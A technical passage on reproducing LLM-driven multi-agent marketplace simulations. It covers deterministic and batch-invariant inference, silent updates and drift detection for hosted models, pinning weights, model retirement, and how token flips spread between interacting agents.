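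The attention kernel must also treat cached and new tokens alike. If a kernel that works in blocks of 32 processes 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones separately, it needs three blocks for the first group and two for the second. If nothing is cached, the same 128 tokens fit into four blocks, and the order of addition differs. Thinking Machines Lab solved this by adding the new tokens' data to the cache before the kernel runs, so that the layout is always the same. This matters for simulations because an agent's prompt often repeats a long history that the server may or may not still have in its cache.

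### Verification and rollback

The LLM-42 system keeps the fast standard kernels and corrects their output. It relies on most of these kernels being position-invariant, meaning that a request gets the same result anywhere in a batch as long as the batch has the same shape. A check that always uses one batch shape will therefore give repeatable results, whatever else the server is doing.

The system first processes the prompt without mixing it arbitrarily with other prompts, so the first output token is repeatable. It then generates a group of further, provisional tokens at full speed with ordinary batching. The verifier feeds this group back through the same model in a batch of fixed shape, adding dummy tokens at the end of a text if necessary, and computes which token should follow each token in the group.

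Suppose the first token is certain and the fast path has added three provisional ones. If all three match the verifier's tokens, the system accepts them and the next token, which the verifier has also computed. If the first provisional token matches but the second doesn't, the system keeps the first, replaces the second with the verifier's token, discards the third and resumes generation from there. Every check yields at least one accepted token, so generation always advances.

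Even when the fast path chooses the same token as the verifier, it may leave slightly different values in the KV cache, which could change a later token. The system therefore overwrites the fast path's cache entries with the verifier's.

Checking only a few tokens at a time uses the GPU inefficiently, but longer checks discard more work after a mismatch. As the number of tokens per check grew from 32 to 256, the amount of regenerated text rose from 6.81% to 46.41%. Gond and colleagues get most of the benefit of both by checking short groups from several requests together, for example 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

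LLM-42, a modified version of the open-source inference engine SGLang, lets a user request determinism for individual calls, while other users' calls skip the verification. This is its main attraction for a commercial server, but it helps a simulation less, because replaying a run requires every call to be repeatable. Even so, when all requests needed determinism, LLM-42 processed more tokens per second than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads, and was 6% slower in the other. The prototype has two limitations that would affect agents. Each check briefly pauses all requests, and the system can't reuse cached prompts between calls, so it must process an agent's long history again every round.

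Zhao and colleagues' CoRun uses position invariance more directly. It processes each prompt alone and then pads every generation batch to the maximum size, so their shape never changes and there is nothing to roll back. It also ties random numbers to the request instead of to its slot in the batch. The padding wastes some computation when the server has few requests.

### What determinism costs

The following figures come from different models, GPUs and workloads, so only the comparison within each row is meaningful.

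| Test | Standard | Deterministic | Deterministic system | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of one matrix multiplication | 527 TFLOPS | 194 TFLOPS | Thinking Machines Lab's kernel | Gond and colleagues |
| 1,000 responses of about 100 tokens, Qwen3-8B | 26 seconds | 55 seconds, or 42 with improved attention | vLLM with batch-invariant kernels | Thinking Machines Lab |
| 11 requests, one of which needs determinism, Llama-3.1-8B | 931 tokens a second | 415 tokens a second | SGLang's deterministic mode | Gond and colleagues |
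| The same 11 requests | 931 tokens a second | 911 tokens a second | LLM-42 | Gond and colleagues |
| One generation step for 32 requests | 19.4 milliseconds | 88.4 milliseconds | Batch-invariant kernels | Zhao and colleagues |
| The same generation step | 19.4 milliseconds | 32.6 milliseconds | CoRun | Zhao and colleagues |

(One TFLOPS is a trillion floating-point operations a second.)

The matrix multiplication result is much worse than the 20% loss that Thinking Machines Lab reported for its own kernel. Gond and colleagues tested the kernel on the matrix sizes of one layer in Llama-3.1-8B, and it lacks several hardware optimisations that cuBLAS uses. Part of the gap therefore reflects unfinished engineering and is not inherent to batch invariance.

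The fall from 931 to 415 tokens a second also comes from an unfavourable case for SGLang, in which one request forces the slow kernels on ten others that don't need them. In larger tests where the server had all the requests from the start, Gond and colleagues found that the deterministic mode cut throughput by 24–36%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the post that introduced the mode, reports that tests with two of its attention kernels took 34.35% longer on average.

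Even the worst of these slowdowns is tolerable for a small simulation. At 415 tokens a second, the 30,000 tokens of a marketplace run take about 72 seconds, compared with 32 seconds at 931. A hundred runs would take two hours instead of just under one. The slowdown matters more for long simulations with thousands of agents, or for models that need many GPUs.

### Support in vLLM and SGLang

Anyone who runs an open model can switch on a deterministic mode in either of the two main open-source engines. Customers of a hosted model generally can't, because only the server's operator controls its kernels. Gond and colleagues observe that deterministic inference is still used mostly for debugging and verification.

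vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation describes the feature as a beta version, which users enable by setting VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1. An earlier release required Nvidia's H100 generation or newer, according to vLLM. The current one also supports the previous Nvidia generation, AMD's Instinct GPUs and certain Intel processors. The list of tested models includes mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The mode fixes the order of addition across several GPUs, except for some unusual matrix sizes that none of the tested models have.

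When SGLang launched its `--enable-deterministic-inference` option in September 2025, it covered only dense models on one or two GPUs. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* documentation now includes a mixture-of-experts example. Agents with long histories benefit from prompt caching, which works in this mode with the FlashAttention 3 and Triton attention kernels but not with FlashInfer. The mode gives every request a seed of 42 unless the user specifies another. With this default, sellers with identical prompts would write identical messages, as they would under greedy decoding, and a hundred supposedly independent runs could all be copies of one run.

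LMSYS tested SGLang's deterministic mode on Qwen3-8B by sampling each prompt 50 times in varying batches. In normal mode, some prompts produced a single text, but one produced 18 different texts. In deterministic mode, every prompt produced only one. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, which checked whether complete sets of logits matched bit for bit. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed all 784 comparisons with either of two attention kernels, and SGLang's deterministic mode passed them all with FlashAttention 3. On Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, neither engine passed every comparison in any category.

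| Deterministic mode and attention kernel, on Gemma 3 | Different batches | Prompt read in different chunks | Text generated, then read back | Cached prompt reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

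A mismatch here means that at least one bit in the logits differed, which often wouldn't change the token. vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3. It is sensible to choose a model from the list and test it with the same attention kernel that the simulation will use.

The third test in the table applies when a simulation is restarted partway through a message. The original run generated the opening of that message token by token, but the new run processes it as part of the prompt. If the engine uses different arithmetic for generating tokens and processing prompts, the continuation may diverge even though the text so far is identical.

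Qin and colleagues built their own engine, Vosti, to avoid all four kinds of mismatch. It selects its kernels before any requests arrive and never changes them, and it reuses cached data only after checking the exact tokens that produced it. Part of its formal proof shows that scheduling and caching cannot affect the logits. Vosti matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models. It generated text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes but slower than SGLang's deterministic ones. The proof assumes that some components are correct, including the compiler that turns the kernels into GPU code.

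None of these systems guarantees the same result after a change of hardware. vLLM's *Reproducibility* page limits its guarantee to the same hardware and the same version of vLLM. Zhao and colleagues exclude from theirs any changes to the GPU architecture, kernel versions, number format and number of GPUs that share each matrix multiplication. A researcher who wants to re-execute a run later therefore has to record all of these along with the model's weights, and keep access to the same type of GPU. An ordinary software upgrade can replace a kernel and change the logits even when the weights are the same.

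### Machine-written kernels

GPU kernels written by language-model agents are a new potential source of batch variance in inference software. The agents usually optimise for speed and for matching a reference result to within a small tolerance. A kernel can meet both goals and still give the same request slightly different results in different batches.

*God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 131 published kernels written by agents. Batch invariance was a meaningful requirement for 83 of them, and 19 of those violated it. One attention kernel used the batch size to calculate how many pieces to divide a sum into, the same choice that Thinking Machines Lab had to fix by hand.

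Bao and colleagues then built BIEvolve, which adds two checks to an existing kernel-writing agent. The first searches the source code for places where batch size affects the order of addition. The second runs the kernel on the same input in several different batches and compares the outputs bit for bit. When a kernel fails, the agent gets an explanation and tries again. Across three agent systems, the share of correct kernels with no confirmed violation rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept 91.8% of their average speed-up.

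In a separate comparison on 200 kernels, running them in different batches found only 55% of the confirmed violations, while checking the source code found 83%. The two methods together found 92%. A researcher who tests a simulation server by sending the same prompt under different loads is using the weaker method. The test is still worth repeating after every upgrade, but identical outputs in a few dozen trials don't guarantee that a run of 200 calls will match.

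## Changes to hosted models and the pinning of versions and weights

Deterministic kernels make a server repeatable only while the model on it stays the same, and most researchers who use commercial models don't control that. They send requests to an endpoint, an address where a provider serves a named model, and the provider can modify or replace the model without changing the name. If a researcher reruns a marketplace simulation six months later, a different model may be running the buyers and sellers, even if the simulation's code is the same.

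### What can change under one model name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change to a deployed system that affects its behaviour without a disclosure linking the change to a named version and a date. Model drift is a broader term for any change over time in the behaviour researchers get under the same model name, whether or not the provider announced it.

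The most basic change is to the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. On 31 July 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek replaced the model behind the name deepseek-v4-flash, according to its *Change Log*. The new model had the same architecture and size but new post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. A provider can also quantise the weights, rounding them to fewer bits to save memory. This can flip close choices, such as a seller's choice between $94 and $95. Abraham and Bucknall checked seven hosting companies and found that only Together AI disclosed the precision of the models it served. It ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in the MXFP4 format, while Groq offered the same weights at an undisclosed precision.

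Providers can also change the system prompt or the safety classifiers used with a model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of X got a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Safety classifiers are separate models that screen requests or responses and can block them. If a stricter classifier blocked messages that proposed a minimum price, the sellers would seem to collude less, even though the model itself had not changed. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default in a way that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently on the two.

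A router decides which server, and sometimes which variant of a model, handles each request. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, including routing errors in up to 16% of requests. Serving software and hardware also matter because they determine the order of arithmetic. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports detecting a change at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

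### Aliases, snapshots and downloaded weights

An alias is a model name that the provider may point at successive versions. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat in nineteen months, from DeepSeek-V2-0517 in May 2024 to DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025. Two came a week apart. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the alias at V4-Flash and announced that the name would stop working on 24 July.

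DeepSeek announced these upgrades, so a researcher who noted the date of each run can look up which version it used, but can no longer reach that version through the alias. Even an improvement can change the results of an experiment. In DeepSeek's own tests, the May 2024 upgrade raised the share of responses in valid JSON, a common data format, from 78% to 85%. If the marketplace agents had to state their bids in JSON, this alone would have let more bids through to the matching program.

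A 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, which compared the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over several months, shows how much successive versions can differ. Chishti and colleagues report that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, and they describe this as a drop without any version change. However, Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study explicitly compared different versions. The study is therefore good evidence of what can happen when an alias moves, but not of a silent update to a fixed version.

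A version number in a model's name doesn't guarantee a fixed version either. The name deepseek-v4-flash referred to a preview model in April 2026 and, from 31 July, to the retrained model. On 10 September DeepSeek retired that model too and temporarily routed the name to V4.1-Flash, which has a new architecture.

A snapshot identifier is meant to name one fixed version of a model. OpenAI's often end in a date, as in gpt-5-2025-08-07, and Anthropic's did too until the Claude 4.6 generation. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. In March 2026, Google Cloud's table of aliases mapped gemini-2.0-flash to gemini-2.0-flash-001 but gemini-2.5-pro to a stable version of the same name. Someone who finds "gemini-2.5-pro" in a log therefore can't tell from the name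 whether the researcher meant the alias or the version.

| What the researcher uses | What stays fixed | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | The name | Everything behind it, including the weights |
| Snapshot identifier | The weights, if the provider keeps its promise | Routing, safety classifiers, serving software, hardware and availability |
| Downloaded weights | The weights, as long as the researcher keeps the files | Only what the researcher changes, such as software or hardware |

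Anthropic states that it does not update the weights or configuration of an existing snapshot identifier. It also states that its router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, which occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour.

A researcher who has to use an alias should record which model it pointed to. Anthropic's *Get a Model* documents a request that resolves an alias to a model identifier. A simulation can send this request at the start and end of each run and save both identifiers.

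### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard rates how well outsiders can follow changes to hosted models. It covers nine developers with public APIs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The ratings rely only on public documents and ordinary API access.

| Property | Developers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers versioned or dated identifiers | 9 |
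| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| Publishes a central list of the snapshots behind its aliases | 2 |
| Names a pinned, callable snapshot in its safety evaluation | 1 |
| Lets outsiders tie an API response to the evaluated version | 0 |

The last two rows matter when comparing a simulation with a developer's own safety tests. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives detailed results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Its API offers gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI doesn't state in the report which dated snapshot produced the results. Anthropic is the only developer that names a pinned snapshot, but Abraham and Bucknall give it partial credit because some of its results are the highest values across several internal versions.

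The zero in the last row also limits what researchers can prove from a simulation's log. An API response usually includes a model name, but the provider supplies that name and outsiders can't check it. Two runs with the same recorded snapshot identifier may have used different system prompts, classifiers or even weights.

Change logs fill only part of the gap. Eight of the nine developers publish one, but these logs cover launches and prices more reliably than changes in behaviour, and only two flag changes relevant to safety. Contracts may also limit researchers who want to test for drift themselves, because six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking or have broader clauses on competing products that could cover it.

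The Scorecard measures disclosure, so a low score doesn't mean a developer changes its models often. One rater assigned the scores, but a co-author then audited the evidence. Better disclosure seems technically feasible. Replicate, one of the hosting companies, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so a researcher who records the hash can later request the same version.

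### Detecting drift from log probabilities

Since providers don't reliably announce changes, researchers have developed ways to detect them from outside. Chauvin and colleagues use log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. Some APIs return these for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The researchers send the single letter "x" as a prompt and request one token of output. This can work because further training or quantisation typically affects all of a model's weights, and so shifts the probabilities even for unrelated text.

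Checking whether two sets of log probabilities are equal would give constant false alarms, because batching and hardware make them fluctuate. The method therefore compares averages. It collects N responses from each of two periods and averages the log probability of every token that appears in either set. If a token is missing from one response, the method fills in the lowest value in that response, since the true value can't be higher. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

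S = (1/n) Σ_i |ā_i − b̄_i|

n is the number of different tokens, ā_i is the average for token i in the first period, and b̄_i is its average in the second. Suppose only two tokens appear, with averages of −0.50 and −1.20 in ten responses from March, and −0.56 and −1.10 in ten from June. Then S = (0.06 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.08.

A permutation test shows whether 0.08 is more than ordinary fluctuation. If the model hasn't changed, the March and June labels are interchangeable. The program pools the 20 responses, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates S. The p-value is the share of splits that give an S of at least 0.08. If 3 of 1,000 splits do, the p-value is 0.003, which is strong evidence of a change.

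Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five open models, each with 58 altered versions. The alterations included further training, removing weights and adding noise. When they compared a random altered version with a random unaltered one, S was larger for the altered version about 92% of the time, compared with 88% for a test based on 100 algebra questions and 67% for an earlier method that compares longer texts. The uncertainty ranges for log probabilities and algebra questions overlap, so the difference in accuracy between them may not be real. But at GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with log probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the longer texts.

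In their field study, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints at 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They compared neighbouring groups of 24 responses and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Across all the monitored endpoints, which had a combined 42.8 years of observation, the rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint-year. It ranged from 2.2 at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI, where the study covered 19 endpoints for a combined 6.9 years.

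Chauvin and colleagues had no ground truth to check these detections against. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Some of the 37 detections may therefore be false alarms, and the strict threshold probably missed smaller changes. The 37 also aren't all separate events, since two of them appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model. Another was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer, the program that converts text to tokens, because the tokens' text changed but their probabilities didn't.

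The method also covers only endpoints that return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned them. It is unclear whether the others change more or less often. Even on a suitable endpoint, the method would miss a change that does not affect the first token, such as a setting that shortens responses at busy times.

### Detecting drift from text

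Leshin and colleagues' Stability Monitor needs only text, so it works with any endpoint. It sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts each response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text. The result is a behavioural fingerprint. For each prompt, the program compares two fingerprints using the energy distance:

D = 2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

X and X′ are responses from the first fingerprint, Y and Y′ are responses from the second, and E is an average over pairs. If responses from different fingerprints are 0.50 apart on average, and responses within each fingerprint are 0.40 and 0.44 apart, D is 1.00 − 0.84 = 0.16. If the model hasn't changed, D should be close to zero. The program adds up the distances for all prompts and runs a permutation test. It then combines the evidence from successive fingerprints, so a small but persistent difference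 can eventually count as a change.

Leshin and colleagues tested this by changing a model on their own server without sending the monitor any notice of the change. On the next fingerprint, the monitor detected each of the following changes: a different model family, a new version, different inference software, and quantisation from 16 to 8 bits. It took 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

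No one seems to have directly compared this system with log-probability tracking. Fingerprints require far more requests, but they can reveal changes that log probabilities do not. Chauvin and colleagues' method uses log probabilities from before temperature is applied, so it would miss a change in how the server samples. Anthropic may change sampling logic, among other things, under a fixed identifier.

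*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a text-only method called B3IT. It looks for prompts on which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely output, because even a small change in the model can then alter the output at low temperature. Its accuracy is comparable to that of methods that use log probabilities, and it costs a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method. However, Leshin and colleagues note that it has to find suitable prompts for each endpoint and may have to find new ones after every change.

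Some endpoints are too unstable to provide a baseline for measuring drift. In November 2025 Leshin and colleagues monitored the open model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct as hosted by several companies. Nearly every fingerprint from DeepInfra registered as a change, while Moonshot, which developed the model, had no changes. Such instability may arise when a provider spreads requests over different types of hardware.

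A casual check is much weaker than either method. Chishti and colleagues ran each of their prompts three to five times and found that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day but failed one test the next day. They suspect an unannounced infrastructure change, but with so few runs, ordinary sampling variation could easily explain the difference.

A researcher could check for drift before the first run of a simulation, between groups of runs and after the last run. Prompts from the simulation itself would suit this check. For example, the program could send seller 3's prompt from round 12 of an old run 50 times each month and compare the prices from month to month. This would miss changes that affect only other prompts, but it would measure the behaviour under study.

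### Updates during a study or a run

Suppose a study assigns the ten marketplace agents to four different endpoints and lasts three months. If each endpoint changes once a year on average, at random and independently of the others, the expected number of changes during the study is 4 × 0.25 × 1 = 1. The number of changes follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of no change is e^−1, or 37%, and the chance of at least one is 63%.

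The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. The other rates below come from Chauvin and colleagues' field study.

| Changes per endpoint-year | Basis | Chance of at least one change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | Highest rate reasonably consistent with no changes in 6.9 years at OpenAI | 35% |
| 0.86 | Average across all providers | 58% |
| 1 | Assumption in the example | 63% |
| 2.2 | Fireworks | 89% |

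If all four endpoints belong to one provider, their changes may not be independent, since a single software upgrade could affect all of them at once. A period without changes would then be more likely, but a change would be more disruptive when it came.

A provider can also update a model in the middle of a run. Suppose it replaces the sellers' model after round 12, so that the new model continues from 12 rounds of prices and remarks generated by the old one. Rerunning the simulation with either version alone is then very unlikely to reproduce the trajectory. If prices jump in round 13, the researcher can't tell whether the sellers were following an earlier agreement or whether the new model tends to set higher prices. A gradual rollout makes the cause even harder to identify, because two sellers in the same round may get different versions.

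A hosted model is unlikely to change during a short run. If each endpoint changes once a year on average, a one-hour run on four endpoints has about a 1 in 2,200 chance of an update, while a continuous two-week run on the same endpoints has a 14% chance. Using an alias can increase the risk. A run that used deepseek-chat from 20 to 30 September 2025 would have involved three models, since DeepSeek upgraded the alias on the 22nd and again on the 29th.

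The simulation should therefore save the time and the returned model name with every response, instead of once per run. Experimental designs can allow for drift between runs, but a run that mixes two versions doesn't represent either of them. Researchers should decide in advance what to do with a run that spans a suspected update, because if they decide afterwards, they may be tempted to discard runs because of their results.

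### Pinning weights in practice

A researcher who downloads the weights and runs the model privately no longer depends on a provider's versioning, but still needs to record the software and hardware. For their own experiments on open models, Chauvin and colleagues published their code, a lock file with the exact version of each Python package, and a Dockerfile, which contains instructions for installing the remaining software. They also named their GPUs, pairs of 80 GB H100s. Someone repeating a marketplace run would need the same information and a little more.

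| Item | What to keep | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The files and a hash of each | The publisher replaces or deletes them |
| Tokenizer | Its files and their hashes | The same text becomes different tokens |
| Chat template | The template and a few complete prompts in token form | The model gets different markers, default instructions or dates |
| Software | A container image, as well as the recipe | A rebuild installs newer versions |
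| Hardware | The type and number of GPUs, and the driver version | The arithmetic changes |

A file hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. With a function such as SHA-256, any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. Recording a hash is safer than recording the name a download site lists for the model, because the publisher can upload new files under the same name.

The chat template, which is easy to overlook, is a small program that combines the system prompt and the messages into one sequence, with markers that show who is speaking. It can also insert default instructions or the current date, and the date would change every agent's prompt each day. Chauvin and colleagues edited the templates of most of their models for training and published the edited versions with their code.

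A container image is a copy of the installed software that doesn't include the GPU or its driver, so these need separate records. A researcher who has all of this and uses deterministic kernels has a good chance of replaying a run exactly by re-executing it, for as long as compatible hardware is available.

Storing model weights costs little. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter, and one with 235 billion takes about 470 GB, though running the larger model requires several expensive GPUs. The main drawback of pinning weights is that it excludes closed frontier models, such as the latest versions of GPT and Claude, whose weights aren't available for download. For a study of whether the agents that companies deploy would collude, even a perfectly repeatable result from an open model is only indirect evidence.

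Using an open-weight model through a hosting company doesn't pin it, because the company can change or withdraw the model. In Chauvin and colleagues' field study, 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models. Baseten announced in *Model Deprecation (DeepSeek v3.1, MiniMax m2.5)* that requests to both models would return an error, but it invited customers who wanted the previous weights to ask about a dedicated deployment. Customers of a closed model have such an option only if its developer offers one.

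### Retirement of hosted snapshots

After a provider retires a model, researchers without access to its weights can no longer rerun a simulation on it. They also cannot run new experiments on the same model, such as a control condition that a reviewer requests. They can still reconstruct the old run from recorded responses.

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail. It retired claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in the model's name. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give only about two weeks for previews. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten these periods. OpenAI set the shutdown of gpt-5-2025-08-07 for 11 December 2026, 16 months after the date in that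 model's name.

Notice can be shorter than the general policy suggests. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on 14 January 2027, three months later. Retirement dates can also change, as in April 2026, when Google moved the date for three Gemini 2.5 models to 16 October, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes*. Researchers using OpenAI's models can check for a planned shutdown before they start, since the API includes a shutdown date in its model information.

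Another platform may keep a retired model for longer. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic's API had dropped it. But the other platform may use different filters and serving software, so a run there isn't a clean re-execution.

A developer can preserve a model's weights without offering access to them. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It said it still has to retire models because the cost of serving them grows roughly in line with their number. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paid subscribers can still use that model after its retirement in January 2026, and researchers can request API access. Anthropic hasn't committed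 to doing this for other models. OpenAI doesn't promise to preserve weights in its retirement policy, but it says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date.

For replay, an error message is better than a substitute model. When Anthropic retires a snapshot, requests to it return an error, so the simulation stops and the researcher knows why. If DeepSeek routes a retired name to a newer model, the simulation instead runs to the end and produces a plausible but different trajectory.

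A request can also stop working before its model is retired. The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that includes the temperature, top-p or top-k settings. Earlier versions reject non-default values only for Claude Mythos Preview and for Claude 4.7 and later models. A researcher who ran the marketplace on Claude Opus 4.6 at a temperature of 0.5 can therefore repeat the request only through an earlier API version, so the log should include the API version as well as the model's name.

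## How a small difference spreads through interacting agents

Seeds, deterministic inference and pinned weights make it less likely that a token will differ between two runs. When a token does differ, its effect on the rest of the run depends on how the other agents and the simulation's code respond to it. The change may disappear within a round, or it may lead the sellers to a different price.

### The chance that a run stays identical

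Suppose every token has the same probability, p, of differing between two runs, independently of the others. A run of N tokens then matches in full with probability

(1 − p)^N

When p is small, this is close to e^(−pN), so the result depends on pN, the expected number of differences. For the marketplace, the formula gives these chances of a match:

| Assumed p | One message (150 tokens) | One round (1,500 tokens) | Whole run (30,000 tokens) |
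|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 74% |
| 0.0001 | 98.5% | 86% | 5% |
| 0.001 | 86% | 22% | practically zero |

A researcher who checks only single messages could easily miss the problem. At p = 0.0001, nearly every message matches when tested on its own, but 19 in 20 runs contain at least one message that differs.

These values of p are assumptions, and measured rates can be much higher. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same texts alone and in a batch of 32. The top-scoring token differed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%). *MarginGate* (2026) reports that 0.3–1.3% of generation steps flipped across five models. Even at 0.19%, a marketplace run would contain about 57 flips, so a replay would practically never match it.

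Assuming independence is also a simplification, because the risk varies with server load and text length. In another test, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching had no effect on texts of 512 tokens. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 shifted the scores at over half of the positions, but a batch of 32 shifted none. An agent's prompt grows as its history accumulates, so its risk could change abruptly between rounds. A test at a single prompt length could also miss the risk.

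### Close calls between tokens

In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's first test, only 4.3% of positions had top-two margins below 0.05. Of these, 62 (4.4%) flipped, while none of the other 31,235 positions did.

In the marketplace, most flips would therefore begin in the remarks. If each message contains one price token and prices flip at the average rate of 0.19%, the 200 prices in a run would produce about 0.4 flips, compared with 57 across all the text. Prices may flip more often than average, since $94 and $95 are closer alternatives than most pairs of words. Even so, a price is more likely to change because the seller read different text than because the price token itself flipped.

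In a further test on 32,640 positions, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 flips with BF16 arithmetic, 45 with the more precise FP16 format and none with 32-bit arithmetic. Finding no flips in a sample of this size is still statistically compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 11,000, at which only 6% of marketplace runs would match. The actual rate may be lower, because the shifts were typically about 870 times smaller in 32-bit than in FP16. If flips become rarer in proportion, about 95% of runs would match.

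The margin can also be used to decide which tokens are worth checking. *MarginGate* describes a server that rechecks a token only when its margin is below a threshold, whereas the LLM-42 system checks every token. Selective checking roughly halved the delay that LLM-42 adds on two models, but a third model produced so many tokens with small margins that the server had to check much more often.

Another approach is to train the model to have wider margins. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did this by penalizing small margins, which reduced flips on mathematics questions by 35%. The share of responses that changed with batch size fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, and accuracy dropped by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The method is still far from exact replay, and it is unsuitable for studying how an existing model behaves because the training changes the model.

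### Routes from one agent to the next

A single agent can amplify a difference on its own, because its words and the results of its actions go back into its prompt. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on a benchmark of 500 software problems. One agent at temperature 0 solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the problems, depending on the run. Trajectories often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then led to different solutions. The tools, not just the model, could have introduced differences, so these figures don't measure the effect of token flips alone.

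Other agents give a small difference more ways to spread. Suppose a flip in round 3 changes one word of seller 2's remark but leaves its price at $94. The matching program reads only prices, so the trades stay the same. In round 4, the other three sellers read the changed remark. If one of them now asks $96 instead of $95, the list of trades may change. All ten agents read that list in round 5, so the changed word can affect buyers even though they never see the sellers' remarks.

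A changed price can spread faster. If seller 2 asks $95 and the last unmatched buyer bids $94, a sale that took place in the original run now fails, and every agent's prompt in round 4 is different. The parser, which extracts the price from each message, can have an even larger effect. If it discards asks it can't parse, one misplaced character can remove a seller from the round.

Agents' memory determines how long a difference can keep affecting them directly. If agents see only the last three rounds, the changed remark drops out of their prompts after round 6. By then another seller may have repeated it or acted on it, in which case its effects remain in the more recent history. If agents write summaries of their experience, a phrase from the remark can stay in memory long after the original message is gone.

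A small difference can spread through response times, which the text of a trajectory may not show. It can make a message longer, so that the message takes longer to generate and arrives after a competitor's. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which assistants chose among proposals from businesses. The first proposal to arrive had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over later ones. The experiment did not test replay, but it shows why a log should record the order of arrival. A fixed schedule of turns removes the effect of delay, but it also removes competition on speed, which the researcher may want to study.

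The order of messages can affect an agent's answer even when the agent receives all of them. Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, sent five prewritten questions to GPT-2, first in one order and then in reverse. The model answered that vaccines were bad when "Are vaccines bad?" came last, after four questions about hurting people, but that they were not when the question came first. This is a single example from a small, old model, at a temperature of 0.01, but because the questions were prewritten, the other side of the conversation couldn't have caused the difference.

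### Where differences die out

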